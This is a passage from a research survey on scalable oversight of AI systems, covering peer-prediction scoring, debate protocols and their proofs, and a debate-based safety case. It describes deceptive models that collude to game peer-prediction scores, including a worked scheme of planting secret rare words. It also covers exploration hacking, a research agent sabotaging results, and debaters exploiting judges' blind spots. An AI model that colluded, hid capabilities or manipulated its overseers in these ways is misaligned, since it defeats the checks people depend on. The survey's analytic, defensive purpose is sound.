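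The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, but less when the preferences came from an ordinary judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. The recovery is impressive for such a small expert, but three of the four copies were honest, so a score that favored the majority could have worked about as well. The same training had little effect on ordinary models, which suggests that it restored answers the model had already learned.

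Qiu and colleagues also conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimization pressure. This experiment is a weak test of that claim, because the researchers chose all the pairs before training began. Unlike the solvers that exploited ordinary judges, the model couldn't try new answers on the expert and learn which ones raised its score.

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments yet. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method in which three small models answer in turn and the last answer serves as the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of math problems. The method uses a score like Qiu and colleagues' to decide how strongly to train each model on its own answer. As written, the formula gives more weight to answers that predict the reference poorly, so the gains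 are weak evidence for rewarding predictive answers.

### When participants share a false belief

Suppose most participants overlook the same bug and call a scheduling program correct. Before seeing any source, the expert assigns a probability of 0.60 to the target's answer, "correct". A source that makes the same mistake might raise this to 0.90 and score 0.41, while one that reports the bug might lower it to 0.45 and score −0.29. The honest source therefore scores lower, unless the expert realizes that others will miss the bug.

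Shared mistakes are common on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. These answers were wrong 13 to 22 percent of the time on three standard question sets and 79 percent of the time on a much harder one. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Giving the model retrieved counter-evidence did help, changing 14 to 27 percent of the wrong answers and only 3 to 6 percent of the correct ones.

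Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that language models predict one another's answers better than they predict the truth. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions 25 times each and tried five methods of combining the answers. One method, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that is more common than the models predicted. None of the five methods reliably beat a single answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, an especially hard benchmark built from questions that leading models got wrong, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time. The models' answers were correlated even when they were given a random string of characters instead of a question.

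These experiments show that answers can predict each other well for reasons unrelated to the truth, but they tested voting rules, so they don't directly refute Qiu and colleagues' score. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items and found every version of the truth serum about one point less accurate than a majority vote. But the truth serum reduced calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, by 21 to 32 percent.

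### When participants coordinate

Deceptive participants can also win by outnumbering honest ones. Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies generally still scored higher, though the results were mixed with three deceivers. Qiu and colleagues offer no guarantee against collusion.

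These deceivers weren't coordinating, since each was only told to lie. Coordinating models could use a secret rule to choose ten rare words from the question and add them to every answer. If the expert gives each word a 1 percent probability without the source's answer and 90 percent when it can copy the word from that answer, the source gains 10 × ln(0.90 / 0.01), or about 45, compared with 0.88 for a helpful answer. The theorems don't rule this out because they assume that each report depends only on the participant's private answer.

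### Why training may not end in honesty

At an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy, but training may never reach that point. If most models in the pool are deceptive at the start, the scores can favor deception, and training on them would make the honest ones deceptive too. The theorems also assume that experts adjust to the participants' strategies, but the expert in the training experiment was a fixed model.

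Another training experiment suggests that a mechanism's equilibria are a poor guide to its effects. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum to make a model less likely to agree with users who are wrong. For each true-or-false question, the model produced a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer. The truth-serum score was the only reward. The share of answers the model changed under user pressure fell from 23 to 4 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent.

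They then compared four peer-prediction mechanisms, two of which reduced this behavior. Making honesty the highest-reward equilibrium was neither necessary nor sufficient, since one mechanism that worked doesn't do this and one that failed does. Both successful mechanisms give larger rewards for rarer answers, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this explains their success, though they tested only one dataset. They also note that the reward elicits what the model believes, which may be wrong.

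### From a ranking to a pass criterion

A peer-prediction score has no natural pass mark, because the highest possible score depends on the question. If the expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.90, even a perfect source scores only ln(1 / 0.90), or 0.11. If the probability starts at 0.05, a source that raises it to 0.10 scores 0.69. A pass mark of 0.50 would fail the first source and pass the second. Changing the expert or the other participants also changes the scores.

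Qiu and colleagues suggest combining many comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess. This puts all the models on one scale, but the best model in a pool may still be wrong most of the time. They see comparing models as the main use, for example to check whether a new version is better than the last. In that case the pool should include other participants, since a comparison between only two depends on the expert's inconsistencies.

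The tester also needs labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small labelled set and keeping the one that works best. A pass criterion could require the chosen expert to score honest participants above planted deceivers on new labelled questions, in the same domain and with the same pool. The tester should vary the number of deceivers to find how many it takes to reverse the ranking.

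Even an expert that passes is better at assessing models than at assessing single answers. If an honest participant outscores a deceptive one on 77 percent of questions, it will win on most of 25 independent questions more than 99 percent of the time. But an accusation based on one question would be wrong almost a quarter of the time, and a model that lies on only one question in a hundred would have almost the same average score as an honest one.

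## Proofs and safety cases for debate

Debate experiments need questions whose answers are already known, but researchers want to use debate on questions without known answers. Mathematical proofs offer a different kind of support by establishing that, under stated conditions, a judge who can check only small steps will reach the right verdict on a very large argument.

### How debaters reach a single false step

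In the proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, opponents narrow a large claim until they disagree about one small step, and the judge checks that step. Papers on the theory usually call the debaters Alice, who defends the claim, and Bob, who looks for a flaw. Suppose Alice supports the scheduling program with this tree of claims:

- When a schedule exists, the program meets every deadline. (False)
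  - Every job appears in the schedule. (False)
    - The program reads in every job. (True)
    - The sorting step keeps every job. (False)
  - Every job in the schedule finishes on time. (True)
    - The program calculates finishing times correctly. (True)
    - It never uses a slot that ends after the deadline. (True)

Bob disputes the claim that every job appears in the schedule, then the claim about the sorting step. The judge reads the few lines of code for that step and sees that when two jobs have the same deadline, the second overwrites the first. Alice loses, although the judge never looked at the rest of the program.

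Each claim in the tree follows from the two below it, so a false claim has at least one false claim beneath it for Bob to choose. If the main claim is true, an honest Alice can support it using only true claims, and she wins whichever branch Bob picks. A tree that splits in two at each of 20 levels has more than a million claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one of them.

Irving and colleagues proved that this lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. However, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know at every level which claim is false, and finding that out may be much harder than writing the tree.

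### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes pointed out in 2020 that real debaters may be unable to find the false claim. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate with the computing power it has. Suppose Alice splits a claim into 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, and one is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob can only guess, so Alice wins 999 debates out of 1,000. If her argument were sound, she would win all 1,000, so the results hardly distinguish a sound argument from a flawed one.

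Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that experiments with human debaters have run into this problem. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so she can't be caught in a deliberate lie about one step.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to restrict debate to problems that honest debaters can work through in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). One debater, Alice, follows an agreed procedure and records the result of every step, including the judgments she expects a person to make. The other debater, Bob, runs the same procedure and points to a step where his record differs from hers, and the judge checks that step.

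An honest debater can win using computation polynomial in the length of the procedure, even against an opponent with far more computation. Honesty is again a dominant strategy. If human judgments are partly random, the proof also requires stability, meaning that small changes in their probabilities have only a small effect on the final answer.

The drawback is that many arguments are too large to work through. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims and the tree has three levels of splits, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubly-efficient debate would reduce the judge's work on such a tree to one question, but the debaters would still have to explore the whole tree.

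### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a debate protocol between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true, so he doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

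Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. Alice says that 66 do, but only 40 of them actually do, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each of the 66 a 61 percent chance of supporting the claim, which implies about 40 supporting papers, too few for a majority. To defend the claim, Alice has to show that his estimates are too low, but whichever papers she picks, about 61 percent of them turn out to support it, as Bob estimated.

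This works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change it. The argument with 1,000 subclaims is not stable, because lowering each subclaim's probability from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the conclusion's probability from 100 to 37 percent if the subclaims are independent. Bob would need extremely precise estimates to expose the flaw. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, which is safe, but not useful if many important questions are unstable.

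The guarantee is also weaker in two respects. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still be dishonest on a small share of them. And it relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. For every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has one that beats it, but Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. That could be a problem in training, where both players' strategies keep changing.

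### Catching a false answer by chance

Li, Xun and colleagues designed a protocol for the same class of problems without these two weaknesses. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines what her answers imply for the main claim. Bob calculates how few wrong answers would overturn her conclusion. If her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks a single claim.

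If 66 of 99 papers are said to support the claim and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong. An answer picked at random from the 66 therefore has at least a 26 percent chance of being wrong. The next table applies this calculation to other cases.

| Rule for 99 papers | Papers said to support the claim | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Chance of picking one | Sensitivity (ρ) |
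|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All must support it | 99 | 1 | 1% | 99 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. For any rule, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the subclaims' weights under this condition. Using the weights that give this smallest sum, Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

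If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her wrong answers would produce the correct conclusion. Her wrong answers are therefore one of those sets, with a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of these answers with probability at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no further advantage.

Over *d* levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least (1/ρ)^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 191 debates are enough to catch Alice with 95 percent probability. If ρ is 50, it takes about 374,000 debates, so the designer has to set a limit on ρ in advance.

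Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box, because the number of verdicts needed also grows as ρ^d. For a tree with ρ of 4 and three levels, any such protocol needs at least 58 verdicts to be right 95 percent of the time. They suggest that beating this limit requires knowing more about how the judge reaches a verdict, which is difficult when the judge is a person.

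Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, and the guarantee covers each question, not just the average. But in the example with three levels, a dishonest Alice might lose only 1 debate in 64, while an honest Alice loses none, so a model would have only a small difference in reward to learn from. Li, Xun and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but their evidence is mathematical and includes no training runs.

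A more basic limitation is that many correct arguments are sensitive. A program works only if all its parts work, and a mathematical proof fails if one line is wrong. When every subclaim must be true, ρ^d is the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so checking claims at random has no advantage over checking all of them. Li, Xun and colleagues consider it natural to distrust sensitive arguments that depend on uncertain human judgments. That distrust is reasonable for a review of published research, but it would exclude the scheduler unless Alice found a more robust argument for it.

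Adding evidence doesn't necessarily make an argument robust. If Alice supplies nine estimates that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 1 in 1,100 cases. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, argues that Alice could supply estimates that all share a blind spot but look independent to every judge. If the blind spot caused half of each estimate's errors, the majority would be wrong about 5 percent of the time.

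### When the judge makes mistakes

These proofs treat the judge's answers at the bottom of the tree as correct, so they guarantee only that a debate ends as it would if the judge had checked the whole tree.

Even rare random errors by the judge matter when a protocol repeats a debate many times. If Alice has to win all 191 debates and the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims, an honest Alice passes only about 15 percent of the time. The tester can allow her a few losses, but then needs more debates to distinguish her from a dishonest Alice. Wrongly accepting false claims does less damage if the errors are random. If the judge misses 10 percent of false claims, the number of debates needed rises only from 191 to 212. But if Alice can tell which false claims the judge will miss, she can build her argument from those, and running more debates will not expose them.

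Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which a judge has limited patience. In their simplest model, the debaters give answers between 0 and 1 and take turns revealing true facts. The judge draws perfect conclusions but reads only *N* facts from each debater. Each debater's score depends on whose answer is closer to what the judge ends up believing:

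score of debater 1 = |belief − answer of debater 2| − |belief − answer of debater 1|

If the question depends on at most *N* facts, the best strategy for both debaters is to give the true answer, because either can reveal every relevant fact. With fewer turns, the error can be large. Suppose a program has three comparisons, each with a 50 percent chance of being reversed, and any two reversals cancel out. A judge who reads one fact from each debater knows about at most two comparisons and still thinks the program has a 50 percent chance of working. Both debaters should therefore answer 0.5, whether or not the program works.

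Under the same formula, training with a biased judge would reward debaters for predicting the judge's mistakes. If the judge will end up 80 percent confident in a false claim, a debater who answers 0.8 beats one who gives the correct answer of 0.

Manipulative debating tactics seem to influence human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers told the models to use these tactics and kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the study doesn't show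 how often trained debaters would discover such tactics on their own.

People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when it spoke second). But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. So some or all of the difference may come from the stories.

A judge can also fail after Bob has found the flaw. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest AI judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A better protocol for finding flaws wouldn't have prevented these mistakes.

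In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots. He proposed juries of human judges as a partial remedy, but warned that they can make a shared bias worse. As with panels of AI judges, a majority vote is less accurate than a single juror on arguments that are likely to fool each juror. Small juries improved accuracy in the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, but those debaters had not been trained to exploit the jurors.

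Buhl and colleagues suggest another possible remedy: letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge. This helps only if the debaters can recognize those claims and the argument still works without them.

### The four claims of the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The company then resets the data center. The safety case rests on four claims.

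| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has become good at debate | More training brings little gain, and an opponent trained against a frozen copy can't lower its score | The model avoids strategies that training would reinforce, or training gets stuck |
| A model that is good at debate is mostly honest | A proof for the protocol, and trial debates in which human verdicts match known answers | Obfuscated or unstable arguments, or systematic errors by the judge |
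| The model stays honest in deployment | A low error rate on fresh questions with known answers, measured between training updates | The model behaves differently in deployment and does harm before the next update |
| The deployment tolerates some errors | Tests of how much damage a malicious agent could do with that many errors | A few errors together, or a single one, cause serious harm |

Showing that training has stopped producing gains isn't enough to establish the first claim. A model might avoid trying a strong counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it, a problem known as exploration hacking. Training an opponent against a frozen copy is a useful check, but the opponent may do the same. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

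The second claim depends most directly on the proofs. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process that would take too many resources to run, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. They then have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process usually finds the truth. The process could reach a wrong answer if Alice uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, since a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. It might also reject true conclusions that researchers reach through experience and can't defend step by step. The sketch gives no evidence for stability.

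The plan also uses AI models to imitate human judges, so a developer has to test both whether people judge the final steps correctly and whether the models reproduce those judgments. Developers can check people against known answers in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to research questions that have none. A judge that performs well at the start can also get worse as the debaters learn, as in the earlier training experiments.

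For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training during deployment. Debates would cover every answer and action, and the developer would update the model at regular intervals. This can correct a gradual rise in errors, but it can't undo damage that happens between updates, so the fourth claim requires a setting in which a few errors can't do much harm.

The error rate a deployment can tolerate depends on how many actions the agent takes. At an error rate of 1 percent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions makes about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chooses those errors to do as much harm as possible. If five well-chosen actions could sabotage a project, a 1 percent error rate would be too high. As an extra safeguard, they suggest putting the final report through several debates and using it only if it passes all of them.

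All four claims have to hold. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 66 percent. Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They offer the sketch to identify the missing evidence.

### The objection from safety engineering

Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI use the name but too little of the method. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, assess the risks and change the design to reduce them. Much of the AI work instead assesses whether a finished model is safe to release.

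Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Test flights matter, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. A safety case written afterwards can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues argue that the old methods still apply to advanced AI, though they expect some people to object that it is too new for them.

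Their criticism covers the whole field, and the debate sketch already meets part of it. Its main evidence concerns how the developer trains the model, and both training and monitoring continue during deployment. But the sketch starts with a model after its initial training and focuses on one danger, sabotage by a research agent. A safety engineer would also ask about other hazards, earlier design decisions and the organization running the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that the organization may matter more as models become more capable.

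These additions would broaden the safety case but wouldn't fill its main technical gaps. A developer could follow every step of established practice and still have no way to detect exploration hacking or to show that judges make few systematic errors.

### Conditions that a tester can check

A proof tells a tester which conditions a debate has to meet, but it is no evidence that a particular judge or model meets them. For the protocol by Li, Xun and colleagues, a tester would need to check at least these:

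- **The subclaims support the main claim.** The tester can include some arguments in which the conclusion doesn't follow from the subclaims, and measure how many of them the judge rejects.
- **The argument isn't too sensitive.** A program can calculate ρ from Alice's answers and the agreed rule, without any labels.
- **Bob chooses subclaims with the right probabilities.** The tester can let a program make the random choice, so that this doesn't depend on Bob's honesty.
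- **An honest Alice can win.** The tester can have her defend claims known to be true and count how often she loses because she can't answer a subclaim or find a robust argument.
- **The judge is right about the final claims.** This requires final claims with known answers, written by debaters who are trying to mislead the judge.

The last condition is the hardest to test. A random sample of final claims would measure the judge's average error rate, but a dishonest Alice chooses which claims the judge sees. The tester should therefore train debaters to find mistakes the judge makes, and report the judge's specificity on the false claims these debaters produce. Even then, a more capable debater may find mistakes that the test debaters missed.
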